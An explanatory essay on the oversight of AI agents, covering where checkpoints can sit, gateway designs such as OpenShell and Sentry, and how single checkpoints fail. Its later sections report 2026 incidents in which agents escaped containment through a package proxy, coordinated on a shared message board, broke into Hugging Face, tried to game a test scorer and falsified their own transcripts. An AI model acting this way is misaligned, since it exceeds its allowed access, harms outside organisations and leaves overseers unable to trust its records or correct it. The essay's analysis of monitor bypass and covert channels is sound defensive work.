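# What a single checkpoint misses in the oversight of AI agents

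## How an agent acts and what a checkpoint can see

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop by software that carries out the actions the model outputs and passes back the results. People use agents to fix bugs, book services and make payments. Overseeing agents means inspecting and recording what they do, and stopping it where necessary. Much of that oversight depends on a checkpoint, a point where someone can inspect an agent's actions and stop them. Engineers call a checkpoint a chokepoint if every action that matters has to pass through it. Whether a checkpoint is a chokepoint depends on the route an action takes from the model to the world.

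### From text to effect

A language model on its own only produces text. It doesn't touch files or servers itself. The software around it, called the harness, turns some of its text into action. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) describes this loop in agents that write software. The harness starts a running record with the user's task and sends it to the model. The model replies with a rationale and one or more tool calls, which are structured requests for the harness to run a named function, such as a shell command or a search. The harness adds the reply to the record, runs each call, adds the results, and sends the longer record back to the model. The loop repeats until the agent finishes the task or the budget runs out.

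Many tools now connect to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in late 2024. The protocol's July 2026 release notes (Model Context Protocol, 2026) show a complete tool call. It is only a few lines of structured text, containing the method (a tool call), the name of the tool ("search") and one argument, the word "otters". The notes also report close to half a billion downloads a month of the protocol's main software kits.

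The draft specification of the Model Context Protocol defines two standard kinds of connection to a tool server, and developers may also build their own. If the server is remote, each message travels as a web request to the server's address. If it is local, the agent's software launches it as a subprocess on the same machine, and the two exchange lines of text over the subprocess's standard input and output, without using a network. Since July 2026, a remote request has had to include the method and the tool's name in its headers, so that a proxy on the route can authorise the call without opening the body. A local call doesn't pass through such a proxy unless someone has deliberately added one.

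Oversight is ultimately concerned with effects, meaning changes or disclosures outside the agent, such as writing a file, sending a message or making a payment. In *Kairos*, Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) give a usable test, which counts an outgoing operation as an effect if its release makes it observable from outside the agent's environment.

The text of a tool call is weak evidence of its effect. Sometimes the two differ without any malice. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reads "clean up old records" as permission for a bulk deletion. Tool descriptions are ordinary prose, tools are not required to declare their side effects, and MCP specifies how agents and tools communicate but not what a tool does when it runs.

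Sometimes an attacker deliberately creates the gap between what a tool call shows and what it does. Joos and Pradel built a tool that checks whether a code patch applies cleanly, as its description says, but also deletes a system file. The call and its output look ordinary, so the transcript doesn't reveal the deletion. Two defences that read only the conversation and the tool calls let it through. Another defence of the same kind avoided the damage, but only because it refused 31 of 39 harmless calls, so the agent never reached the harmful one. The tool was one of 340 attacks that Joos and Pradel ran against coding agents. In some of the others, the agent simply ran a project's own tests, and a test did the damage. With no defence in place, 99.41% of the attacks succeeded. Researchers designed these attacks to succeed, so the figure doesn't show how often such things happen in ordinary work.

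### Four places for a checkpoint

The connection to the model is one place to put a checkpoint. Everything the model reads and writes passes through it, including the task, the rationale, the proposed calls, and the results that the harness sends back. A check here can withhold the model's reply before the harness acts on it. It can inspect only text, which shows what the model requested and what the tools printed.

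A tool gateway is a proxy between the agent and its tools. *Causality Laundering*, an April 2026 paper, describes a gateway named ARM that runs each MCP call through a series of policy layers, any of which can deny the call. Such a gateway receives the tool's name, arguments and returned result, but no information about what the tool does internally.

A network proxy receives traffic leaving the machine or the company's network. The traffic can come from any program, whether or not it appeared in a tool call, but the proxy has to decrypt it to read the contents. Work that stays on the machine doesn't pass through the proxy.

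The last candidate is the isolation boundary, the edge of the container or virtual machine in which the agent runs. A monitor there receives the file and network operations that cross the boundary, regardless of which program caused them.

A checkpoint has to do more than sit in the path of an agent's actions. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) separates mediation (observing and evaluating an action) from enforcement (blocking the action, changing it or rolling it back). A proxy that only logs actions observes them but doesn't enforce anything.

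### What a checkpoint would have to guarantee

The standard for such checks dates from the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted users with different security clearances to share one computer and had to assume that one of them might be hostile. A barrier around the machine would not help, because the hostile user would have a legitimate account. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference a program makes to another program, data or a device against a list of what that program's user may do. One can picture the list as a grid, with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and a privilege such as "read" or "write" in each cell.

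Anderson required that nobody be able to tamper with the mechanism, that the system always invoke it, and that it be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

The system must always invoke the monitor. If an operating system suspends the check for some programs, Anderson wrote, those programs become part of the security apparatus, and they too must be tamper-proof and small. He applied this rule to GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the operating system itself mostly ran with that check switched off. Counting the operating system as part of the monitor would bring the monitor to 200,000 or 300,000 instructions, which nobody can verify. Similarly, any agent harness, local tool server or build machine that acts without a check belongs to the security apparatus, even if nobody has thought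 of it that way.

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder made the always-invoked condition a design principle called complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They pictured protection as a wall around each object, with a door in the wall and a guard at the door. This picture shows that the guard is useless without the wall. They required the system to check access during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as in normal running, and to have a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. They also advised designers to be suspicious of schemes that save time by remembering an earlier decision, because the authority behind it may have changed.

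In *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) apply complete mediation to language-model agents. Like Saltzer and Schroeder, they insist on a check at every attempt, not just the first. Identifying the source of each request may be the harder part. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) reports that in the coding agents it examined, every tool subprocess, MCP server and sub-agent (an agent that another agent starts to do part of its task) inherits the same credentials. A service that receives a request under those credentials can't identify which of these components sent it.

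Harm can also get past a check that runs every time and follows its rules exactly. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there had permission to write in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there and allowed the request, and the debugging output overwrote the billing information.

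Hardy concluded that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, its own permission and that of the user who invoked it, and could not state which it was using for which file. The term "confused deputy" now means a program with legitimate authority that someone leads into using that authority for their own purpose. The term has come back into use with AI agents, and the Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* names the confused deputy as a risk for MCP proxy servers. Hempel and colleagues apply the term to the agent itself, because an agent that follows instructions an attacker has planted in a web page or a file can work against the person who gave it the task while staying entirely within its authority.

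### One repair in seven steps

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. The agent runs in a container on the developer's laptop and has permission to change the project folder, which is outside the container. The model and the company's issue tracker run on other firms' servers. The company has installed all four checkpoints. Its tool gateway covers hosted MCP servers, which provide its hosted tools, and its network proxy can decrypt traffic.

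In the table, "text" means that the wording of a request or result passes through the checkpoint. "Effect" means that the change or disclosure itself passes through, so a check there could stop it.

| Step | Connection to the model | Tool gateway | Network proxy | Isolation boundary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Query the hosted issue tracker | Text of query and answer | Text and effect | Effect | Effect |
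| Read a file through a local MCP server | Text of the call; then the effect, when the contents go to the model | Nothing | Nothing until the contents go to the model | The read, if the file lies outside the container |
| Run a script | Text of the command and whatever the script prints | Nothing | Effect, for network requests only | Effect, for whatever leaves the container |
| Download a package | Text of the command | Nothing | The download, but not what the package does when it runs | The download, and later anything the package sends or writes outside |
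| Write a file that will execute later | Text, if the agent writes the file by a tool call | Nothing | Nothing | The write, but not what the file will do |
| Start a sub-agent | Text of the request; the sub-agent's own text only if it shares the connection | The sub-agent's calls to hosted tools | The sub-agent's traffic, if it runs on the same machine | Effect, if the sub-agent runs in the same container |
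| Commit code that a build server runs with its own credentials | Text of the commit | Nothing | The code on its way out, but not the build | The code on its way out, but not the build |

The gateway's column is nearly empty, partly because of how this company set things up. The company could improve this by putting its local tool servers behind the gateway too, or by allowing the agent only hosted tools. But the script, the download and the commit run through the shell, and shell commands are not MCP calls. To bring them under the gateway, the company would have to take away the agent's shell or move it behind the gateway as a tool. Even then, the gateway would receive only the command that runs the script, not the actions the script takes.

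By contrast, something passes through the connection to the model at every step, which makes it an attractive place to keep a record. At all but two steps, though, it is only a description of the work. The exceptions are the query and the file's contents on their way to the model provider, where the disclosure is itself text. Even then, the query is only a proposal at this point, and the harness can still send something different.

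The file that executes later raises a different problem. Hempel and colleagues work through a case in which an outside set-up guide leads an agent to install a hook, a small script that the version-control software runs at each commit. Many legitimate projects use hooks, so a monitor that blocks them all breaks normal work, but allowing them all lets a planted one in. The evidence that would distinguish a good hook from a bad one doesn't exist until the hook runs. A checkpoint can therefore see the effect itself, the file write, in time to stop it and still lack the grounds to decide whether it should.

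The build server runs the committed code on another machine, with credentials that may well allow more than the agent's own. Each of the four checkpoints receives at most the code or a description of it, not a record of what the code does once the build server runs it. Like Hardy's compiler, the server combines authority from the company with content from whoever committed the code, and it has no way to keep the two apart. Checking the code's effects would require a checkpoint at the build server or at the services it calls.

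### The assumption, and five ways it fails

It helps to write the assumption down. Let E be the set of all effects that the agent can bring about, directly or through others. Let C be the part of E that is consequential, which is to say the effects that somebody would want to stop or at least know about. Let M be the set of effects that the checkpoint checks before they take hold. Oversight through a single checkpoint assumes that

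C ⊆ M,

or in words, that every consequential effect is among the checked ones. Note that E contains what the agent *can* do, and that its log can't settle the matter. The log lists members of M. A consequential effect outside M leaves no entry, so a spotless log is what one would find whether or not the assumption holds. Somebody has to list the possible routes independently and see where each one goes.

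*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) gives one of the strictest statements of the condition. It defines the agent as every process that runs for it: the model, the code that drives it and anything those two start. Mediation is complete only if the agent, so defined, has no unmediated way to act. The usual way to ensure this is to run the agent in a sandbox that holds no credentials and has no network route except perhaps to the model provider. Given complete mediation and some further assumptions about the tools and the checker, the paper proves that its constraints hold for any agent, even a hostile one. It also notes that safety does not strictly require full isolation. An agent may keep direct access to a service if nothing it could do through that access would break the required properties. In the notation above, effects outside M are fine as long as they are also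 outside C.

Other designs openly depend on the same condition. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) guarantees its promised properties if every operation with side effects waits for release before it acts. That depends on how the operator sets up the deployment, and the paper meets the condition through engineering rather than proof. *Causality Laundering* (2026) likewise credits ARM with complete mediation because, under the deployment model it assumes, ARM is the only proxy between the agent's software and the tool server, with no alternative path. A conditional theorem is reasonable, but a company that buys the gateway still has to make sure the condition holds, which is harder than proving the theorem.

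*Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) gives some indication of how hard complete mediation is in practice. Son, an independent researcher, wrote an experimental operating system with a tool gateway in its kernel, then listed 59 paths from an agent to the rest of the system. A check covers 43 of them, 10 only read data or touch nothing that the gateway governs, and 6 reach resources with no check. An earlier version of the paper claimed 123 paths and 100% coverage, but Son withdrew that claim. One system proves little about others, but Son set out to achieve complete mediation and controlled all the source code. A company that assembles its agents from other firms' parts presumably has a harder time even listing the paths.

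Oversight through a checkpoint can fail in five ways, and a remedy for one often doesn't help with the others.

An effect may bypass the checkpoint entirely. The local file read listed in the table, for example, does not go through the tool gateway. The remedy is to close the path or move the checkpoint.

An effect may be hidden in permitted traffic. The query to the issue tracker passes the gateway, but its wording or timing could carry information that no reader would notice. Security researchers call this a covert channel, a way of passing information through something not meant to carry it. Routing more traffic through the gateway doesn't help, since this traffic already goes through it. Hempel and colleagues exclude covert channels from the attacks they consider, and Son excludes signals in the timing and size of tool calls, so neither paper's guarantees cover this failure.

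Another agent or service may produce the effect, as the build server does. Ciliberto and colleagues observe that removing the agent's own access does not change unsafe behaviour by a service.

An attacker, or the agent itself, may gain control of the checkpoint, after which neither its approvals nor its records can be trusted. Son objects that much current safety software runs as a library inside the agent's own process, with the same privileges, and so fails Anderson's tamper-proof condition even when no one has attacked it.

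Finally, the checkpoint may receive the effect and misjudge it. Anderson's monitor had a list to consult, but nobody can write a full list for an agent, because whether an action such as a bulk deletion is right depends on what the user wanted. Hempel and colleagues acknowledge this. Their monitor settles what it can by fixed policy and passes the remaining cases to a language model or a human reviewer, either of which they assume to be well-meaning but not necessarily correct.

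The share of harmful effects a checkpoint stops is the share it receives (its coverage) multiplied by the share of those it judges correctly. Suppose a checkpoint receives 95% of the harmful effects and judges 90% of those correctly. It then stops 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, or 85.5%, and misses 14.5%. The misses are made up of the 5% that never reach the checkpoint and the 9.5% that reach it but are misjudged. Improving judgement would help more in this case, since perfect judgement would cut the misses to 5%, while perfect coverage would only cut them to 10%. If coverage were 70%, improving coverage would help more, since even a perfect judge would then miss 30%. The chance of at least one miss also grows over a long run of work. If ten harmful effects occur independently of one another, a checkpoint that stops 85.5% of them has about a 21% chance of stopping all ten.

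This calculation assumes that harmful effects are spread randomly across the available paths. That is reasonable for accidents, but too optimistic when an attacker or an agent looks for a way around the checkpoint. If all the harmful effects occur through one unchecked path, the checkpoint covers none of them, regardless of its average coverage of ordinary traffic.

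## The case for sending everything through one gateway

A large company may have hundreds of agents, some on laptops, some in containers and some inside other firms' products. Eventually someone will ask which of them called the payments server last Tuesday, on whose authority and with which model. This example comes from *NVIDIA OpenShell Secures the Agent. Who Governs the Fleet?* by Tigera, which sells a gateway for answering such questions. The argument for such products is that if one unchecked path can undo the benefit of checking all the others, a company should give its agents a single path and guard it well.

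The gateway may be a tool gateway, which sits between the agent and its tools, or a model gateway, which sits between the agent and the model. Vendors call a tool gateway an MCP gateway if the tools use the MCP protocol. The software company Red Hat offers a preview of an MCP gateway that puts many tool servers behind one address, so a company can set access rules and rate limits for all of them at once. Red Hat describes this pattern as the consensus among large companies that adopt MCP, though it has a commercial interest in the claim.

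### One log, one policy, one switch

In *Agent Observability Belongs at the Gateway*, Callahan begins with the weakness of letting each agent's software keep its own log. Such logs may be missing, switched off, cut short or out of date, and different products record different things. Callahan writes that a company relying on all of them to report cleanly has no real observability, only hope. A gateway also has a security advantage, because an agent that can write files on its machine can often write to its own log, but it can't edit a record that the gateway keeps on another machine.

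A single policy is also easier to check than a scattered one. According to NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack*, companies commonly spread their rules across prompts, harnesses and infrastructure until nobody can find the authoritative version. NVIDIA's OpenShell is an open-source runtime that keeps each agent in a sandbox and checks its outbound requests. As NVIDIA (2026) describes it, OpenShell includes a "policy prover", which uses formal logic to check whether a policy's permissions stay within a ceiling set by the organisation. If they don't, the prover can identify a specific action that would exceed the ceiling, according to NVIDIA's product page. This helps reviewers who have to approve policy changes, but the proof doesn't cover actions that are never checked against the policy.

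The stop switch also benefits from a single gateway. According to NVIDIA's *Inference Routing*, a changed credential or model setting reaches running OpenShell sandboxes within about five seconds, without a restart. Callahan asks whether a company can stop one agent without stopping everything. Changing these settings can't do that, because all the sandboxes under one OpenShell gateway share a model provider. To stop one agent, the operator would have to shut down its sandbox, which OpenShell also manages centrally.

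Callahan also gives a financial reason for using a model gateway. It records how much each team and task spends, which context the agents keep resending, and which expensive jobs fail. A company might well install one to save money and get the oversight too.

### The connection an agent can't do without

The most interesting argument for a model gateway is that a coding agent depends on its model throughout a task. The agent has many ways to read a file or fetch a web page, so a guard on any one of them is easy to bypass. But it needs a reply from the model on each turn of its loop, and Callahan describes these model calls as "the heartbeat of the agent loop." If the model runs only on its provider's servers, the agent has to send a request there every time.

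Some text from every step an agent takes passes through its connection to the model. A model gateway on that connection therefore also collects reports of work that no tool gateway received, and it can prevent the agent from choosing another step by withholding the model's reply. Someone who can set up only one checkpoint and knows little about what the agents will do has good reason to put it there.

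Cutting an agent's connection to the model prevents its next decision but doesn't stop actions already under way. A program started by one command can keep running for hours. Callahan also concedes that a gateway alone can't show whether a shell command modified a file or a tool call had further effects, and wants companies to combine the gateway's record with those from the machine, the tools and the source-control system.

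The argument also assumes that the agent's software sends its calls through the gateway. Developers can set the gateway's address in each agent's configuration, but they may forget, and the agent may be able to change it. As NVIDIA says in its account of the agent stack, a control is not effective if the agent can decline to invoke it. A firmer method is to redirect the calls in the operating system's kernel. Finneran (2026), in *Enchant Your AI and APIs with eBPF Magic*, demonstrates how to intercept agents' model calls there and send them through a gateway without changing the agents' code.

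### What the gateway does with a request

Suppose again that an agent fixing a failing test needs to look up an issue in its company's hosted tracker. Products differ in the details, but the request goes through roughly these steps.

1. The gateway identifies the sender. In Red Hat's example, the request has to carry a signed token from the company's identity server, and the gateway turns away any request without a valid one.
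2. It checks the request against the policy. For the kinds of traffic it can parse, OpenShell can allow a read and block a write to the same service.
3. It adds the credential. The agent never holds the real key to the tracker, only a placeholder, which the gateway replaces once the checks have passed.
4. It forwards the request to the tracker and returns the answer.
5. It records what happened. Tigera's gateway logs each decision with the agent's identity and, for a model call, the model that actually answered.

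The first step is harder than it sounds. RedMonk's *Access Control for Agentic Software Development with Bobby DeSimone* (2026) is an interview with the head of Pomerium, another gateway company. DeSimone asks whose permissions an agent should have if everybody in a chat channel can use it. It could have those of the channel member with the fewest, but DeSimone expects the question to get messy quickly. DeSimone would rather authorise each action separately, taking into account who created the agent, who called it and whether the call came through another agent. Tigera says that OpenShell authenticates people and components but only supplies agents with credentials, and so gives them no proper identity. Tigera sells a product that provides agent identity, but the gap would matter to anyone who wanted to use the log to establish who did what.

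The third step, credential injection, does the most to keep agents using the gateway. An agent that contacts the tracker directly sends a placeholder instead of the key, so the tracker rejects the request even if the company forgot to block the direct connection. For model calls, OpenShell goes further. It removes any credential the agent supplied and adds the operator's, so a key the agent picked up elsewhere is useless on that route. It also replaces the requested model with the one the operator chose.

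NVIDIA's *Providers* describes the method's limits. The proxy can replace a placeholder in a request's address or headers, but it doesn't alter the body or the cookies. It also has to decrypt the traffic first. If the operator hasn't set it up to decrypt traffic to a destination, that traffic goes through unread, with the placeholder still in it. The agent then can't use the company's key there, but it can still send anything to services that don't require a key, such as public websites and open package registries.

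Injecting the key at the gateway stops an agent from stealing it, but not from misusing it. The gateway adds the real key to every request that passes the policy, including requests the agent makes because of instructions an attacker planted. The gateway can therefore become a confused deputy, using the company's authority to carry out an outsider's instructions. The quality of the policy check then matters more than how safely the key is stored. Storing all the keys in the gateway also lets anyone who breaks into it use them all.

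Many developers prefer to give agents command-line programs, because models already handle them well. According to RedMonk's introduction to the interview, DeSimone argues that MCP will win out because it makes it much easier to keep credentials out of the agent's sandbox. This reasoning is sound for hosted tools, since a hosted MCP server can keep its keys on its own machine. A command-line program runs beside the agent and usually reads its key from a file or setting there, which the agent can read too.

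This advantage comes more from where the server is hosted than from the protocol, though. An MCP server that runs on the agent's machine needs its key there too, unless something else supplies it. Placeholders can also do for command-line programs much of what DeSimone wants from MCP. For example, NVIDIA lists GitHub's command-line tool among those that work with OpenShell's injected credentials. MCP still has the advantage of putting each request's tool name and arguments in a standard form, which makes the policy easier to write.

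### NVIDIA Sentry

If a gateway runs on the same machine as the agent, anything the agent does to that machine can affect the gateway. To address this, NVIDIA designed Sentry to run the checkpoint on a separate processor. It announced Sentry in September 2026, after several AI developers had reported agents breaking out of the environments meant to contain them. In its launch post, NVIDIA (2026) compares agents to web pages and argues that the web became safe because browsers stopped trusting the code in the pages they displayed, not because web developers promised to write safe code.

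*Inside NVIDIA Sentry* (NVIDIA, October 2026) describes the design. The agents run on a server's main processor. Sentry runs on a BlueField-4 data processing unit, a second processor that handles the server's network traffic and runs its own software. The server can reach the model only through this unit. If the separation holds, an agent that took over the entire main processor still couldn't switch Sentry off or rewrite its rules, and its model calls would still have to go through Sentry.

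Sentry also inspects more than an ordinary gateway does. One component is a proxy that examines traffic in both directions, and another reads the server's memory while the agent runs. According to Lockwood's *Vera BlueField-4 STX*, NVIDIA's traffic inspection can block a request itself, while its memory inspection reports to an outside security system. When a change in memory raises an alarm, stopping the agent therefore takes a further step.

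The memory inspection is still useful because it helps identify which of several programs with the same credentials sent a request. According to the summary at the top of NVIDIA's post, Sentry can compare the container that sent a request with a known fingerprint and a list of approved software. That evidence comes from the machine and doesn't depend on the agent's description of itself.

Of Anderson's three conditions for a reference monitor, Sentry best satisfies the one requiring protection from tampering. It also plausibly meets the condition of always being invoked, at least for calls to the model. It seems unable to meet the third, that people can analyse the whole mechanism, because NVIDIA built the proxy on Envoy, which is general-purpose networking software, and, according to NVIDIA's summary, also uses AI models to classify the agents' communications. The same summary claims that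 Sentry contains an agent within milliseconds, but that measures how fast it acts after a decision, not how often the decision is right.

Buyers also have to trust NVIDIA. Kerravala (2026), in *Nvidia built the AI factory*, recalls that security researchers found a critical flaw in NVIDIA's software for running containers in 2025. That was a different product, but a widely used protective layer can spread its own faults widely. Vellante (2026), in *Nvidia's scale-in play*, agrees that agents make independent enforcement more valuable, and observes that providing it would deepen NVIDIA's hold on its customers' infrastructure. Sentry also needs NVIDIA's hardware, so it can cover a company's agents in a suitably equipped data centre without covering those on its developers' laptops.

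### What has to hold

A gateway can check every consequential effect only if the agent has no other network path, no other usable credentials and no model outside the gateway's reach, and if nothing the agent produces will run later somewhere else. The gateway cannot enforce most of these conditions.

A proxy can't block traffic that bypasses it. Tigera acknowledges that its gateway can't stop a program in a laptop sandbox from opening a direct connection, and it proposes that OpenShell do so by blocking every exit except the one to the gateway. OpenShell has no basis for judging whether a particular agent should make a particular tool call, so the gateway does that. Tigera says it drew this design from published documentation and has not tested it. Sentry is physically placed so that model calls must pass through it, a guarantee that depends on the server's wiring and on nobody adding another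 route. Even a closed network permits some destinations, and one of these may provide a route to others, as a package proxy did in one of OpenAI's incidents in 2026.

Of the conditions a gateway depends on, control of credentials is the one it can do most to meet itself. It can keep the keys it holds hidden from the agent and remove any others from requests that pass through it. But it has no control over a key left in a project file or a saved browser session, which the agent could use over another route. The sandbox has to keep the agent away from those files, and service owners can help by issuing keys only to the gateway. Neither measure stops the agent from using services that need no key.

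The argument from dependence rests on the condition about models, which is getting harder to meet because anyone can now download and run capable models. NVIDIA's OpenShell documentation points to a set-up with the model inside the sandbox, so the agent's calls need never leave it. That may be sensible for private data, but it removes the regular model calls that an outside gateway was supposed to monitor. A second hosted model causes a milder problem. If the policy allows direct connections to another provider, OpenShell applies its ordinary network rules to that traffic instead of its special handling for model calls. To rule out both problems, the operator has to restrict which programs can run in the sandbox and which providers it can contact.

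No gateway setting can control later execution, such as when a build server runs code that the agent committed. The company could block all commits, but then its coding agent couldn't deliver code. NVIDIA's account of the agent stack lists the general problem as a common gap: a permitted service can move data or create new computing resources outside the intended controls.

NVIDIA is open about how much depends on these conditions. In the same account, it calls any path around the controls "an architectural defect", admits that enforcement in the infrastructure can fail, and tells vendors to state exactly which paths they cover and what they leave out. It is fair to hold NVIDIA's own products to that standard. For Sentry, that would mean saying that "the only path to the model" refers only to model calls, and that buyers still have to account for the agent's other paths to the outside world.

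### What a partial gateway still catches

Supporters of gateways can grant all of this and still recommend one. Callahan describes gateway records as "necessary, not sufficient", and the faults on Callahan's list are mostly ordinary: agents stuck in a loop, tool calls that fail repeatedly, sudden jumps in spending, long sessions that make no progress, and passwords pasted into prompts. An agent with one of these faults isn't trying to evade oversight, so it uses the route its developers set up. A gateway on that route will receive the evidence, and a person or program can step in while the agent is still running.

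This seems right, and it is a better argument than the claim that everything passes through the gateway. A company with no gateway would probably miss many such faults until the bill came. But the argument is weaker for refusing requests than for recording them. A gateway can record that an agent has made the same failed call forty times without affecting the agent. If it refuses a request, the agent still has a task to finish and may look for another way to do it. NVIDIA's launch post attributes the 2026 breakouts to tools, time, ambiguous instructions and a push to think "outside the box", rather than to any single new capability. So an agent on an ordinary task can end up looking for a way around the checkpoint without an attacker or any ill intent, and the refusal itself may prompt it to do so.

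That makes it harder to separate accidents, which a partial gateway catches, from deliberate evasion, which it misses. A company whose gateway covers only some of the paths should at least check what the agent did after a refusal, which requires records from the paths the gateway doesn't cover.

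## The 2026 incidents that tested the single checkpoint

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that agents in tests or training had acted on outside systems in ways nobody intended. These cases are the best public evidence of what agents do when a checkpoint refuses them. Most come from cybersecurity tests, in which a developer measures how dangerous a model could be by asking it to break into a practice system. The people who run such tests have more reason than most to think about containment.

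### OpenAI's package proxy

The fullest account is OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on an intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI ran each test run in a separate container. The agents had a shell and could install software packages, but OpenAI didn't want them to contact public package registries directly. Instead, an internal proxy running Artifactory, a third-party product, fetched packages for them and kept copies. Some workloads could also read web pages through a separate, centrally controlled cache. In the cybersecurity test at the centre of the incident, the agents were allowed to connect to anything outside the test environment only through the package proxy, according to OpenAI's first disclosure of the intrusion on July 21 (OpenAI, 2026).

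This is close to what gateway sellers recommend, which is to block every exit except one and put a proxy there. The design relied on agents using the proxy only to install packages. But a package proxy has to reach the internet and store files, and the agents found other uses for both abilities.

The first signs came from training runs on ordinary tasks. On May 8 OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible task, which was to complete a spreadsheet from linked documents it couldn't open. The agent tried to reach the internet through the proxy and failed. On May 12 another agent, which needed a protein database file, left a note in the proxy's storage asking any agent that had the file to upload it. By the next day other agents had found notes like this and begun writing their own.

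The agents didn't need to break anything to do so, because OpenAI had given them a shared credential that let them leave files on the proxy. Saltzer and Schroeder also required a design to reliably identify the source of each request, and this one didn't because the agents all used the same credential.

On May 26, agents got through the proxy to the internet for the first time. Around then, more than six weeks before the intrusion, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and noticed internet access that the rules forbade.

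On June 26, agents working on the cybersecurity test, ExploitGym, gained administrator control of the proxy. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to the test and recognised that agents were using the proxy as a message board and as a way to reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop.

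It went on for another week, until the agents' heavy use brought the proxy down late on July 4. Responders investigating the outage found an unauthorised account and other changes that showed the agents had taken control. OpenAI took the proxy offline, rebuilt it, removed the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the flaw the agents had used. But the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board or what it meant, and the repairs left many agents sharing one store and one exit. Testing resumed on July 7, and on July 8 agents were back on the internet and had started a new message board.

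The July 9 incident is especially relevant to the argument for a single path. An agent broke out of its sandbox into the surrounding virtual machine and tried to reach the internet from there. OpenAI's outbound network controls correctly refused the connection. The agent then got out through the package proxy, whose traffic those controls had to allow.

From July 11 to July 13, agents broke into Hugging Face, using flaws in its systems and credentials that its users had exposed online. They ran code on 41 of its production workers, copied four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to one of its computing clusters. They went from one worker to several clusters in under 13 hours. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions in its forensic analysis, according to The Decoder.

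Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether the intruder had affected its data. On July 19 an alert about unusual activity by the proxy's accounts led OpenAI's responders back to ExploitGym, and they began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later. On July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, compared findings with Hugging Face, and realised that the two companies were probably investigating the same intruder. By then, 55 days had passed since agents first reached the internet through the proxy, and Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

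### Impossible tasks and a shared board

OpenAI's report also helps explain why the agents searched so hard. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which (22%) no model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of those the agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the board.

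In this incident, harmful effects clustered on an unguarded path instead of spreading evenly across all paths. An agent that could finish its task in the intended way had little reason to study the proxy, but one with an impossible task had little else to try. Testing the proxy on ordinary package requests would have given OpenAI almost no information about how well it would withstand an agent with an impossible task.

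OpenAI also let outsiders examine what the agents had done. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, spent six days at the company. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents took part in the main message board between July 8 and July 13. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

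OpenAI describes the agents as trying to steal the answers, but METR found that they were mostly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many already had a way to produce the expected answer, or were confident that their task was impossible, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts to see how they had obtained the answer. If METR is right, the agents were trying to get around what they took to be a second check on their behaviour, as well as a network rule.

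Some of them also falsified their records. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts METR examined, about 7%, contained tool calls that didn't match what had run. All the cases METR found were small tests, though it warns that larger or subtler ones would have been harder to detect. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors rely on, but this is hard to reconcile with METR's finding because OpenAI supplied the altered transcripts.

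The falsified records weaken one claimed advantage of a gateway, that an agent can't edit a log kept on another machine. These agents changed what their own machine reported, so a log kept elsewhere would have stored the false report. Their preparations were still visible in the transcripts, and a careful reader could have noticed something was wrong, but nobody read them in time.

### What OpenAI changed

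On July 20 OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running. It required every workload in its research containers to run in a small virtual machine, and at first it denied them outbound network access. It cut their connection to the package proxy and later removed the proxy from that environment. By July 25 it had stopped all training and use of the internal research model that had done most of the damage.

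Under the longer-term design, a network counts as closed only if high-risk workloads cannot reach the internet, either directly or through another service. At most, they can get a cached copy of internet content for specific needs. The ban on indirect access matters most, because OpenAI's agents already had no direct connection before the incident. To apply it, somebody has to trace where each permitted service can connect, and then where those connections lead.

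OpenAI is also putting two layers of network isolation around these workloads, one at the sandbox and one at the wider cluster, so an agent that defeats the first should still face the second. Further controls are meant to stop a workload or a compromised service from changing its own network boundary. OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that the workloads can still reach, and developing tools that use its own models to check regularly for weaknesses. It has also expanded its monitoring, including automated reading of models' reasoning.

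These measures address the right failure, but no outside party has confirmed that they work. OpenAI and METR had agreed to leave the safeguards and the planned repairs out of METR's investigation.

### Environments that Anthropic believed were closed

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, a Claude model reached the internet and then broke into a real organisation's systems. The six runs made up three incidents, all in environments connected with one outside partner, Irregular.

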